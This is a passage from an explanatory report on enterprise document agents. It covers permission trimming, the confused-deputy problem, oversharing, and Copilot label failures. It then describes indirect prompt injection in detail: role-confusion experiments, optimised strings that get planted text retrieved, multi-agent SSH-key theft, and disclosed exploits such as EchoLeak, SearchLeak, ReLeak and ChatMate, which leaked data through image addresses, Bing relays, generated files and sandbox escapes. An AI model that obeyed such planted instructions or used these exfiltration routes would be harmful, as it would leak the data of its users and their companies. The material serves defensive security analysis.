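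When an insider or a legitimate partner wrote the document, the company needs to check it against a record that this person can't change. For the notice period, this could be a countersigned copy in the legal department's separate archive, or confirmation from the employee who negotiated the contract. Checking every entry in the memo this way would take longer than writing it by hand, so it makes sense mainly for terms that have changed since the last review and would cost the company money if they were wrong.

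## Whose permissions the agent uses

A company that restricts who can change its files also has to decide which files an agent may open. Software checks each request against a set of access rights, which can be the employee's, the agent's own, or a set that the company grants for a single task.

### Three sources of authority

In the simplest arrangement, the agent acts with the employee's rights. Copilot works this way, and Microsoft describes its access as "always scoped to the signed-in user's permissions". In the supplier task, the agent can open the forty contracts, the employee's mail and anything else the employee is allowed to open. The company doesn't need a second permission system, but the agent has far more access than the task requires. It doesn't need the employee's emails about pay to compare renewal terms, for example. An attacker who takes control of the agent through a planted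 instruction gets all of that access.

An agent can also have a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. The agent can then work when nobody is logged in and give every employee the same answer. But the account can usually open more files than the person asking. If software checks only the account's rights, an intern who can't open the payroll file can get its contents by asking the agent. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, call this "tool-mediated disclosure".

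A service account with narrower permissions limits the damage if someone steals it. Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) warns developers against Sites.Read.All, a permission that gives access to every SharePoint site in the company. The engineers used Sites.Selected, which gives no access until an administrator adds a site. However, this permission doesn't determine which employees may see which files on the added sites.

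Rights granted for one task are the narrowest. For the supplier comparison, the agent might get permission to read the suppliers folder, create one file and share it with the finance team, all expiring when the task ended. But nobody knows in advance exactly what a task needs. Two of the forty contracts were email attachments, and the agent learned of the amendment only by reading a renewal clause. With rights to the folder alone, it would have compared thirty-eight contracts and perhaps reported an outdated renewal date. It could ask for more access, but then a person has to judge each request, and Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous ones.

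### The confused deputy

The case for task-specific rights goes back to an accident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time in the 1970s. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) recounts it with some details changed. Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. Tymshare let the compiler write files in a system directory called SYSX so that it could store usage statistics there. The compiler also let each customer name a file for debugging output.

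Tymshare's billing records were in SYSX too. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The customer wasn't allowed to write to that file, but the compiler was. The operating system checked only the compiler's licence, so the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Hardy argues that the code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when Tymshare added the licence. From then on, the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and no way to indicate which one it was using to open each file. A check for the billing file's name would not have protected the other sensitive files in SYSX. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. By Hardy's last count, the rule for opening a file contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

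A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its own or its user's authority for someone who lacks that authority. A document agent with a service account can repeat the Tymshare accident almost exactly. Suppose an employee asks it to summarise "Payroll 2026", a file the employee isn't allowed to open. The agent reads the file with its own permissions and returns the contents.

An agent that has only the employee's rights avoids this version of the problem, but it can still be a confused deputy for someone else. For example, a supplier's contract may mention "the buyer's approved budget". The supplier has no right to see the budget, but the employee does, so the agent may open it because the contract refers to it. Hardy's compiler got the file name from the customer running it, but an agent can also pick up file names from any document it reads.

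Hardy's remedy is the capability, a token that both identifies a file and authorises its use. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file. Typing the name of the billing file would achieve nothing, because the customer holds no capability for it. In UT Austin's lecture slides, *The Confused Deputy*, a small launcher program handles this step by opening the output file and passing the compiler only that open file.

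The screen on which an employee starts a document agent could play the same role. The employee selects the suppliers folder, and the launcher gives the agent access to only those files and one empty memo. The agent then can't open the budget, even if it finds a reference to it. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a security vendor's blog post, recommends capabilities for AI agents based on Hardy's story. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) proves that capabilities and access lists are fundamentally different.

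Capabilities suit a compiler better than an agent, because a compiler needs the same few files every time. They also don't stop a program from misusing a file it has permission to use, so the agent could still write a false price in the memo.

### How permission trimming works

Permission trimming has to apply the right person's access rights to an index that many people share. Microsoft's engineers describe how they did this for a customer with highly sensitive documents:

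1. A program reads each file from SharePoint, along with the list of people and groups who may open it.
2. It works out the file's effective access list, including any rights the file inherits from its folder or site.
3. It replaces names and email addresses with permanent ID numbers, because people change their names and addresses.
4. It stores the allowed users and groups next to each passage in the index.
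5. When an employee asks a question, the search engine receives the employee's ID and groups together with the query. It returns only passages whose access lists include one of them.

Arceo and Narsing express the goal as a formula. For a query *q*, a user *u* and a document collection *D*, a secure search returns

{*d* ∈ *D* : relevance(*q*, *d*) > θ and P(*u*, *d*) = permit}

where θ is the minimum relevance score and P is the access policy. The two conditions are independent. A payroll file can be the best match for a question about pay whether or not the person asking may open it, so better ranking can't substitute for the second condition.

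A company can easily lose the access lists at step 4 when it connects an outside source, such as a wiki. The blog post *Why Copilot Without Security Trimming Is Just a Very Polite Insider Threat* warns of a shortcut in which a technical account reads every page and copies it all into the index. Unless each page's access list is copied too, the permissions developed over years in the original system don't apply in the index.

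### Filtering before or after ranking

The search engine can apply the filter while it searches, or it can rank everything first and then remove forbidden results. Both methods hide forbidden passages from the employee, but filtering afterwards can leave the search with no results. Suppose the software needs five passages and fetches the best 25 from the whole index. If all 25 belong to other departments, the filter removes them all, even if the employee's own files contain the answer.

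Arceo and Narsing measured this with a search engine that could only filter after the search. They report that recall at five, the share of relevant passages that reach the final five, was 100% in an index of 100 passages, 10% at 1,000, 1% at 10,000 and 0.2% at 50,000. They also report 100% recall at every size for engines that filter during the search. A company's index has far more than 50,000 passages, so the order of filtering and searching also affects accuracy.

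Microsoft's engineers also object to late filtering because the forbidden passages reach the application before the filter runs, and a programming error there could expose them.

### Access lists that arrive late

The index holds a copy of each access list, and the copy can be out of date. If a manager leaves the HR department on Monday and the copying program next runs on Wednesday, the manager can still get answers from HR files on Tuesday. Microsoft's engineers acknowledge this weakness in their design and suggest copying sensitive material more often or having SharePoint trigger an update whenever permissions change. Their customer accepted a limited delay.

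In *Copilot Agent Still Providing Responses After SharePoint Permissions Changed* (Zeeshan, 2025), a thread on Microsoft's support forum, an administrator complained that an agent was still answering from a site after he had blocked access. A support worker replied that permission changes can take 24 to 48 hours to reach the index, but also told him to check his settings, so the delay may not have been the only cause. The security company Knostic reported a similar gap in Copilot that let users extract details from a file they could no longer open. Microsoft has since fixed that gap.

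A second check after the search would close most of the gap. The software could check in SharePoint whether the employee currently has permission to open each of the ten chosen files, and drop any that fail. Checking ten files takes little time, but checking millions for every query would be impractical. Neither check removes what the agent copied into its notes or memory while the employee still had access.

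### Several tenants on one index

A fault in trimming is most serious when several tenants share an index. Tenants are business units, customers or partners that use the same computers but must not see each other's data. Giving each tenant a separate index and model is safer but expensive. Arceo and Narsing, of the software company Red Hat, propose a three-layer architecture. The first layer labels every passage with its owner when the file enters the system. The second checks whether the user may search a collection, then filters the passages. The third is a shared language model, which receives only the passages that the second lets through.

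The design assumes that the model may leak anything in its context, so the filter has to run before the software builds that context. The agent's loop runs on the company's server because someone could tamper with it on the user's machine.

They tested the architecture with three invented tenants (finance, engineering and legal) that had 100 documents each. In 300 probes, a user from one tenant asked for another tenant's documents. Without the filter, between 98% and 100% of the probes returned at least one forbidden passage. With it, none did. They also ran 90 probes containing prompt injections, such as instructions to ignore the rules or claims to be an administrator:

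| Where the loop ran | Filter | Injection probes that leaked | Median response time | Requests per second, 25 at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's side | No | 72 of 90 | 3.6 s | 5.4 |
| User's side | Yes | 0 of 90 | 3.4 s | 4.2 |
| Server | No | 56 of 90 | 7.5 s | 2.2 |
| Server | Yes | 0 of 90 | 6.4 s | 2.6 |

The filter adds only about 19 milliseconds to a search, so the small differences between filtered and unfiltered response times are probably noise from the outside service that ran the model. Neither filtered version leaked anything in the test, but when the loop runs on the user's side, a tampered program could call the unfiltered search. Moving the loop to the server prevents this but adds about three seconds per request.

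The zeros follow almost directly from the design. If every passage has the correct owner label and every login identifies the right user, as Arceo and Narsing assume, a filter on ownership can't return another tenant's passages. The experiment therefore shows that their software works, but it doesn't test whether a company will label its files correctly. The invented tenants also shared no files, whereas a real company has overlapping teams, guest accounts and exceptions for individual files. Arceo and Narsing concede that access policies become harder to manage as these multiply.

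The injection result is similarly narrow, because the probes only tried to reach other tenants' data. No prompt could change the filter, which is an advantage over relying on the model to refuse, but the filter would not stop an attack that used files the employee is allowed to open.

### Conversations and caches that cross users

Trimming protects only what passes through the search. To save time, software may keep a cache of earlier answers and reuse them when someone asks the same question. If it matches answers by the question alone, the answer it gave an HR director about next year's staffing could go to an intern who types the same words, because no search takes place and nothing is trimmed. The software has to match answers by the user's access rights as well as by the question.

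Conversations carry the same risk. If a director and an intern share a chat with an agent, a passage the agent retrieved for the director is still in the context when the intern asks the next question. Arceo and Narsing recommend storing each tenant's conversations separately and checking access again at every turn, though their experiments cover only retrieval.

Leftover data can easily reach the wrong person, even in an ordinary email service. TrustLayer (2025) traced a January 2025 fault in one such service to a software update that failed to clear the text of one message before processing the next. The service then attached the old text to the new email. The new email's recipient was correct, so no check on the recipient would have caught the error.

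### Files that too many people may open

In all these faults, someone sees data that they have no right to see. With oversharing, by contrast, the software applies the access rights correctly, but those rights are wider than the data's owner intended, so a test of the trimming system would find nothing wrong.

A TikTok comedy sketch by the consultant Kyler Cheatham made news in December 2026. In it, an employee named Brenda asks Copilot for help with her first-quarter goals. Copilot finds a file called "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share" and advises her to plan for her job ending in February. In the Fortune article *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, John (2026) asks whether this could happen in a real company. Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the security company Zenity, told John that Zenity had seen "many cases" of agents revealing important information to employees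 who should not have had access. He named no companies and gave no numbers, and Zenity sells software that monitors agents.

John repeats Microsoft's documented position that Copilot shows only data the user has at least permission to view. That is accurate but doesn't contradict the sketch, because Brenda may well have had permission. Sites open to the whole company and groups that nobody has reviewed in years give employees access to files they have never heard of. Microsoft calls oversharing one of the most common risks when a company introduces Copilot.

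Links that work for everyone in the company may be less dangerous than they seem. Microsoft explains in its indexing documentation that a file shared this way enters a person's own index only when that person opens the link. The link doesn't add the file to the company-wide index.

Bargury replies to Microsoft that permission systems "were built for humans" and relied on friction to deter the curious. An employee who could open 200,000 files and spent one minute on each would need more than eighty working weeks to look through them, while an agent can search them all in seconds. Ordinary enterprise search was already fast, but Brenda would have had to suspect a restructuring and search for it. In the sketch, she asks about goals, and the system finds the file because its meaning is related to her question.

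Both sides are partly right. The excessive permission is the underlying fault, and it existed before Copilot. But a company that had relied on files being hard to find loses real protection when it introduces an agent, even if no permissions change. Microsoft can also widen Copilot's reach without changing permissions. It told customers in a notice that, from late May 2026, Copilot would by default draw on private communities and events for users who already had access to them.

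Correcting years of permissions takes time, and Microsoft offers temporary measures. It suggests that a pilot cover no more than 100 popular, low-risk sites. Companies can also use Restricted Content Discovery, which hides a site from Copilot and company-wide search without changing who may open it. Collab365's *Microsoft tightens SharePoint restricted content discovery for Copilot* explains that files from a hidden site could still appear if the user had recently viewed, edited or shared them. Microsoft (2026) announced in July that it would close this gap.

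Bargury doubts that hiding files is enough. According to People Matters, he compares keeping data away from agents to "Whac-a-Mole" and advises companies to assume that agents will find it, detect when they do, and react quickly. Monitoring makes sense as an addition, but an alert can't undo the disclosure if Brenda has already read about her dismissal.

### The confidential emails

A company may want to keep AI away from some files that the user is allowed to open. It can enforce this with data loss prevention (DLP) rules, which stop software from processing or sending marked data. For example, a Microsoft customer can label an email "Confidential" and set a DLP policy that excludes such emails from Copilot.

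In early 2026, Copilot Chat summarised some of these emails anyway. In a 3 February notice to customers (CW1226324), Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their labels (quoted in Office 365 for IT Pros, *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information*, 2026). Other folders seemed unaffected, but TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* points out that sent messages presumably contain earlier incoming ones from the same thread.

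The fault lasted for weeks. The Stack's *28 days later Copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore* reports that Microsoft began deploying a fix within three hours of logging the fault, but later dated the fault to 21 January and was still monitoring the fix on 19 February. According to Office 365 for IT Pros, customers first reported the fault on 21 January, so it may have begun earlier.

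In a statement to The Stack, Microsoft said that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see, and that its access controls and data protection policies "remained intact". The first claim is plausible because the emails were in the users' own folders, but the second is true only in the sense that the policies were still switched on. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* argues more convincingly that the policy concerned what the AI was authorised to process, not what the user was cleared to see. The NHS, Britain's public health service, tells staff that Copilot can access everything they may view except what they label "Official Sensitive", so staff who follow that advice depend on the label working.

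An agent makes the failure more serious. Only the author of the email sees a summary in a chat window, but an agent could put the same summary into a memo and share it with the finance team, possibly without the label.

The Office 365 for IT Pros article describes a test after the fix, in which its writer sent a confidential message about an invented "Project Bunny" and then asked Copilot about it. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the content. So even with the policy working, Copilot confirmed that the message existed, which was harmless here because the person asking had written it.

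### When every file is permitted

Even when trimming and labels both work perfectly, the agent can reveal a secret, because software checks each file separately. Suppose one of the supplier contracts is with a firm that will help 60 dismissed workers find new jobs from February. The facilities calendar, which everyone can open, shows that the lease on the Aarhus office ends in March. The staff directory lists 60 people in Aarhus. None of these sources mentions a closure. If the purchasing employee asks the agent to explain upcoming changes in supplier costs, it could combine all three and report that the company is closing the office.

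In the formula for secure search, P(*u*, *d*) is "permit" for each source. The secret is a conclusion drawn from all three sources together, and access lists don't have entries for conclusions. Listing forbidden combinations would be impractical, because forty contracts alone form 780 pairs and more than a trillion possible sets. The company could have moved the outplacement contract to a restricted folder, but only if someone had foreseen the inference.

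The agent did not breach any permissions, since the employee could have drawn the same conclusion by hand. But an employee would normally have to suspect a closure before comparing a contract, a calendar and a directory, whereas the agent might compare them while answering a different question. The conclusion might also be false, because the 60 dismissed workers could be spread across several offices. In that case, the memo would start a false rumour even though its three citations were accurate.

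A request can also have an improper purpose even if it reveals no secret. A manager may be allowed to read the team's calendars to arrange meetings. If the manager asks an agent to rank the staff by their number of medical appointments, the agent reads only entries the manager may see, but the ranking has nothing to do with meetings. An access list records who may open a file, but not why. The NHS's *Guidance for IG professionals* requires staff to assess the lawful basis for each task that uses personal information, so permission to read the calendars wouldn't settle whether the ranking is lawful.

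Task-specific rights would help here. An agent that arranges meetings needs to know when people are free, but not the titles of their appointments. This protection fails if the manager gives a false reason for needing the titles. The request can still serve as evidence, because Copilot saves prompts and responses in the user's mailbox, according to the NHS. The manager's words would be better evidence of the purpose than a log of opened calendar entries. But Microsoft lets users delete their chat history, so the company would need to keep a copy that the manager can't delete.

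## Instructions hidden in documents, and how data leaves

An attacker with no access rights can exploit an employee's access by writing instructions into a document that the employee's agent will read. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) named this attack indirect prompt injection in *Not What You've Signed Up For*. They showed that text on a web page could take control of Microsoft's Bing Chat when it read the page, and argued that connecting a language model to outside content blurs the line between data and instructions. The best models now resist most attempts, but in November 2026 Microsoft was still fixing flaws that could let a single email make Copilot leak company data.

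### Why a model obeys text it should only read

A model receives a single sequence of tokens, in which software uses role tags to mark whether each part comes from the maker, the user, a tool such as file search, or the model itself. Developers train models to give these roles different authority. A model should do what the user asks and treat tool output only as information. A supplier's contract arrives as tool output, so a model that always respected the role tags would never follow instructions in the contract.

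Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, argue that models identify the source of a text mainly by how it sounds. They took neutral passages from the web, wrapped each one in five different role tags in turn, and recorded the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally for each token. A simple classifier, called a probe, then learned to predict the tag from the activations. The passages were the same under every tag, so the probe could learn only the effect of the tags. For a token *t* with activations *h*ₜ, the probability that the model represents the token as user text is

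Userness(*t*) = P(user | *h*ₜ)

The probe gives similar scores for reasoning, tool output and the other roles.

When the researchers applied a probe to a conversation about gardening, the model's reasoning passages scored 85% for reasoning. They scored 83% with all the tags removed and 85% with tags that wrongly marked the whole conversation as user text. In a larger test on four models and 200 conversations, real users' messages still scored 76–88% for userness when the tags marked them as tool output. By the same mechanism, a sentence in a supplier's contract could pass for the employee's own request if it sounds like something an employee would type.

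This role confusion also predicted which attacks worked. Ye and colleagues put one command, to send out a secret file, into 212 frames, some of which claimed that the user had written it. They hid the framed commands in web pages and had an agent summarise the pages, 1,000 times in all. The agent obeyed in 2% of the attempts with the lowest userness and 70% of those with the highest. Even among frames that claimed to come from the user, attacks with higher userness succeeded more often.

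Attacks that imitated the model's own reasoning also worked. Plain hidden commands succeeded in 0–2% of attacks on most of the tested agents and in 26% of attacks on the weakest, gpt-oss-20b. Adding fabricated reasoning in favour of obeying raised the rates to 56–70%. In a related test with harmful chat requests, the researchers had another model reword the fabricated reasoning to keep its argument but remove the target model's characteristic style. The success rate fell from 61% to 10%, so the style evidently mattered far more than the argument.

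These experiments are good evidence that style can override tags in the models the researchers could examine. But the four models they probed had only 20 to 120 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and outsiders can't inspect the activations of the leading commercial models. Ye and colleagues also conclude that today's models resist injections mainly by recognising attacks they have seen in training. If that is right, a model with excellent test scores could still fail against a new style of attack.

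### Five conditions for a theft

Even an obedient model leaks nothing unless several other things go the attacker's way. In the supplier task, a theft would need all five of these conditions:

1. **Entry.** The attacker gets text into something the agent can read. Here, a supplier emails a contract that contains an instruction.
2. **Retrieval.** The text reaches the model's context. The agent opens the contract to find the notice period.
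3. **Obedience.** The model follows the instruction, which tells it to collect the other suppliers' prices.
4. **Access.** The agent can open the files with those prices, because the employee can.
5. **Exit.** The prices leave the company, perhaps through the sharing function.

The chance of a theft is the product of five probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier conditions hold:

P(theft) = P(entry) × P(retrieval) × P(obedience) × P(access) × P(exit)

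If any factor is zero, the product is zero, so a defender has to block only one condition completely. Willison's three-part test covers entry, access and exit, which depend mostly on how the vendor and the company set up the system. Researchers have measured retrieval and obedience, which depend more on the attacker's skill and on the models.

### Getting the planted text retrieved

Many earlier experiments bypassed retrieval by putting the hostile text directly into the model's context, for instance by having the user ask about the "latest email" when the latest email was the attacker's. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested whether an ordinary question would retrieve the text. They took 100 questions from each of 11 public collections, which ranged from 26,000 to 8.8 million documents. For each question, they planted one hostile text and checked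 whether it appeared among the top five results.

Ordinary planted text never did. A hostile text *m* reaches the top five for a query *q* only if

cos(*q*, *m*) > cos(*q*, *p*₅)

where *p*₅ is the genuine passage that would otherwise rank fifth. An instruction to steal data has little in common with a question about, say, travel expenses, so its similarity is too low.

The researchers then added a short string, usually ten tokens long, before each hostile text. A program chose the string by scoring many candidates with the embedding model and keeping those that raised the similarity. It needed no access to the document collection or the model's internal workings. On seven of the collections, strings of five to ten tokens made retrieval nearly certain. On the two hardest, strings of about 15 tokens typically raised the retrieval rate above 80%. With OpenAI's embedding model, a string cost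 about $0.21 per question.

The attack's success depended on how closely the competing documents matched the question, but not visibly on the size of the collection. In the largest collection, the fifth-ranked genuine passage had an average similarity to the question of 0.75 where the attack succeeded and as much as 0.82 where it failed. A folder of forty contracts with nearly identical notice clauses might therefore offer some protection for questions about notice periods, but less for questions that only one or two files can answer.

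Chang and colleagues claim near-100% retrieval across 11 benchmarks and 8 embedding models, but they compared the eight models on only one collection, of financial questions. An attacker also has to know or guess which embedding model the victim uses. Strings made for a small Qwen model retrieved the attacker's text in only 10% of cases when the search used OpenAI's model, although strings made for OpenAI's model worked in 74% of cases on average across the eight. The tests covered vector search without keyword matching or a reranker. Microsoft's search also uses keyword matching, so the figures may not apply to Copilot.

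Attackers can also succeed without optimised strings. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot by researchers who didn't know which embedding model Copilot used. They wrote one long email covering many office topics, so that when it was split into passages, some passage would match questions on any of those topics. An agent that opens every contract in a folder will read a hostile one however badly it matches the question.

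### One email in a team of agents

Chang and colleagues also tested the full attack, using real emails from the energy company Enron. They wrote ten questions an employee might often ask and planted one hostile email for each. The agents frequently reworded the questions before searching, but the optimised strings still caused them to retrieve the hostile email almost every time.

What happened next depended on the request and on the design of the system. A single agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o sent a fraudulent link to all of the user's contacts in 92–98% of runs. It was much more cautious about running a program that stole SSH keys, which are credentials for logging in to other computers, and did so in only 2–4% of runs. But when several GPT-4o agents divided up the work, the theft of the keys succeeded in 72% of runs, and in 80% with the strongest version of the attack. (The paper's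 abstract gives "over 80%", while its results give 80% with a standard deviation of seven points.)

The likely reason, according to Chang and colleagues, is that the agent that ran the program received it from another agent and saw neither the email nor the user's question. A claim can lose its citation when one model passes it to another, and information about the command's suspicious origin seems to have been lost in the same way. The smaller GPT-4o-mini leaked the keys 36–42% of the time in the multi-agent system, less often than GPT-4o. The researchers attribute the lower rate to its failure to follow instructions consistently.

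GPT-4o dates from May 2024, and current models resist injections much better, so 80% is too high an estimate for a product on sale today. The retrieval results should stay valid for longer because the embedding model, not the language model, determines which emails the search returns. The difference between the two thefts also matters for office work, because emailing everyone in an address book or sharing a folder of contracts looks like a normal task, whereas running a strange program looks dangerous.

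### Four flaws in commercial products

Security companies have demonstrated complete attacks on products from Microsoft and Google, and both vendors have fixed the flaws. Aim Security reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025 and published the details on 11 June, after the fix, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). It was a zero-click attack, meaning that the victim only had to use the product normally. The instructions arrived in an email that anyone could send. Microsoft's filter for injected instructions let the email through because it read like a message to the employee and never mentioned an AI system. The data then left in the address of an image that the employee's browser tried to load.

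Two other safeguards should have stopped this. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but missed links written in certain ways. The browser loaded images only from approved sites, but one of those sites, a Microsoft service, would fetch an outside address on request and so passed the data on. Ravia adds that the email could also stop Copilot from citing it, so the answer didn't show the employee where the problem came from.

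In December 2025, Noma Security disclosed GeminiJack, a similar flaw in Google's Gemini Enterprise. An attacker shared a document, calendar invitation or email that contained instructions. When an employee's ordinary search brought up the item, Gemini followed the instructions by searching the company's connected data and putting the findings into an image's address. Google changed how Gemini Enterprise worked with its underlying search system before Noma published.

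Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, an attack that needed no hostile document, on 15 June 2026. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes a link to a genuine Microsoft page, with the attacker's instructions where a search query should be. If an employee clicked the link, Copilot followed the instructions as if the employee had typed them. Perfect role tags wouldn't have helped, because the text arrived through the user's channel. Copilot then searched the employee's mail and again put the result into an image's address. Microsoft's software neutralised such images only once the answer was complete, but the browser loaded the image while the answer was still appearing. The list of approved image sources included Bing, which fetched the outside address.

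The Aim researchers, who now work for the network security company Cato, returned to Copilot in 2026 and found three more zero-click attacks, which they call ReLeak. Infosecurity Magazine reports that an email again got past Microsoft's injection filter, but that the data could now leave in three ways:

- Copilot put the data into an image's address, and Bing fetched it.
- Copilot created a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file with the data inside a web address, and Microsoft's background software visited that address.
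- Copilot ran a program in its sandbox, a sealed environment for running code, and the program sent the data directly to an outside server.

The file route worked even if nobody opened the file. In tests, the data left one to eight minutes after the conversation had ended (Antipov, 2026, *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*). The sandbox route contradicted Microsoft's documentation, which said that the sandbox blocked outgoing traffic (Punto Informatico, *ReLeak*).

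| | EchoLeak | GeminiJack | SearchLeak | ReLeak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Gemini Enterprise | Microsoft 365 Copilot search | Microsoft 365 Copilot |
| Entry | Outside email | Shared document, invitation or email | Link that the victim clicks | Outside email |
| Retrieval | During an ordinary question | During an ordinary search | Not needed | During an ordinary request |
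| Obedience | Email passes the injection filter | Gemini follows the shared item | Copilot treats the link's text as the user's | Email passes the injection filter |
| Access | Whatever is in Copilot's context | Connected company data | Mail, calendar and files the victim can open | Mail and files the victim can open |
| Exit | Image, through a Microsoft service | Image | Image, through Bing | Image through Bing, generated file, or sandbox |
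| Disclosed | June 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 | December 2026 |
| Fixed | By June 2025 | Before disclosure | June 2026 | September and November 2026 |

In both of the earlier Copilot cases, the data left through a service the browser trusted because it belonged to Microsoft. The list of approved sites was based on who owned each site, but the important question was whether a site would forward data to someone else. Microsoft fixed SearchLeak in June 2026, but Cato's researchers still found a way to use Bing as a relay that summer, which Microsoft closed on 15 November.

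ReLeak's other two exits exist because Copilot gained the ability to create files and run code. Any one of the three exits was enough to leak data, so closing one would have left the attacker with two. Closing exits one by one is a reasonable emergency measure for a vendor, but it doesn't stop the assistant from obeying hidden instructions. Cato's researchers blame ReLeak on Copilot's failure to tell outside content from legitimate instructions.

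HeadTopics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開* describes how another team, at the data security company Rubrik, escaped Copilot's sandbox earlier the same year with an attack called ChatMate. The victim uploaded an ordinary-looking document, and instructions hidden in it opened a two-way channel to the attacker, who could then send requests to the victim's Copilot and receive its answers. The victim saw only a harmless reply about the document. The sandbox had no internet connection, but the computer it ran on did. Microsoft fixed the flaw in April 2026 and paid Rubrik $48,000.

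### Severity scores and missing victims

Published severity ratings are a poor way to compare these cases. The usual scale, CVSS, runs from 0 to 10. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft labelled SearchLeak critical but scored it 6.5, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* explains that Microsoft lowered its score because the victim had to click, while the database scored the attack as if no click were needed. Microsoft was right about this, since the attack in Varonis's own account begins with a click. TechRadar reported a rating of "10/10", probably because it mistook the "critical" label for a score.

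Of the three ReLeak flaws, only the one in the sandbox had a public score, 8.6, when Cato published its report. Antipov reports that it was revised from 7.4. These scores mainly describe what an attack requires and how much harm it could do if it succeeded. They don't measure how likely it is to succeed.

None of the four finders reported a real theft. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected by EchoLeak, and Cato knew of no victims of ReLeak. This is only partly reassuring, because a company watching its network might have noticed nothing unusual during an attack like SearchLeak. The browser contacted only Bing, and Microsoft's own computers sent the request to the attacker's server. Microsoft can see more than its customers can, but it has an interest in reporting that nobody was hurt.

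Aim, Cato, Noma and Varonis, which found the flaws, have the opposite interest because they all sell security products. Ravia's account of EchoLeak closes by promoting Aim's own safeguards, and the same interest may have influenced Cato's complaint that Microsoft has made "too little progress" since EchoLeak. The flaws themselves are well established, because Microsoft issued fixes and registered public identifiers for those in its products. But the published accounts don't show how often such emails would succeed, and a finder can try hundreds of versions and publish only the one that works.

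ReLeak's researchers automated this search by having AI agents write test attacks, study Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt, according to Antipov.

### How well current models resist

Tests of the models themselves record how many attacks were tried, so they can give a success rate, and the best results have improved greatly. Anthropic uses a benchmark built with the security company Gray Swan and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. TechFeed describes it as 28 scenarios with 1,130 attacks, covering programming, tool use and operating a computer through its screen. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the results from the model's system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model. Gray Swan published its own comparison in December 2026, reported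 in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

| Model | Published by | Attack succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic, July 2026 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic, July 2026 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic, July 2026 | 5.5% |
| Meta's Muse Spark | Anthropic, July 2026 | 16.5% |
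| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic, July 2026 | 20.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan, December 2026 | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Gray Swan, December 2026 | 2.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Gray Swan, December 2026 | 64.7% |
| Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan, December 2026 | 94.3% |

The two sets of results may come from different scenarios, so the small gap between Opus 5 and Gemini 4 Argon means little, but the difference between 2% and 94% matters. A company that builds its own document agent on a weak open model takes on a risk that buyers of the best commercial models mostly avoid.

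Gray Swan is more independent than the developers. It funds its public tests itself, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, but it also develops benchmarks with Anthropic and Nvidia. Working with Gray Swan doesn't seem to have helped Nvidia, whose model came last.

In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the newer Claude Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test, but it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in a test of security tasks. The two results concern different threats. Resistance to planted text wouldn't necessarily have stopped SearchLeak, because the attacker's words arrived as the user's own request.

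Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections and 99.99% of direct ones in OpenAI's own test. The gap matters for document agents because instructions hidden in contracts and emails are indirect injections, which the model resists less well. OpenAI used a different test from the one used for Opus 5, so the similar failure rate of about 3% doesn't show that the two models are equally safe.

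Results also vary with the setting, even for one model. On Anthropic's shared benchmark, single attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded 0.5% of the time. In a programming environment, an attack tool that adapted to the model's responses succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts, or 2.09% with Anthropic's additional safeguards, according to VentureBeat. The adaptive tool probably explains only part of the roughly fourteenfold difference between 0.5% and 7.03%, because the tasks also differed.

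The most encouraging result is for web browsing, where The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 failed in all 129 test scenarios. Professional attackers had worked on 129 web environments for Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had kept out of training. If the Opus 5 tests used the same environments, the model can't simply have memorised the pages, though it may have learned to recognise the kinds of attack. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, by the usual rule of dividing three by the number of trials.

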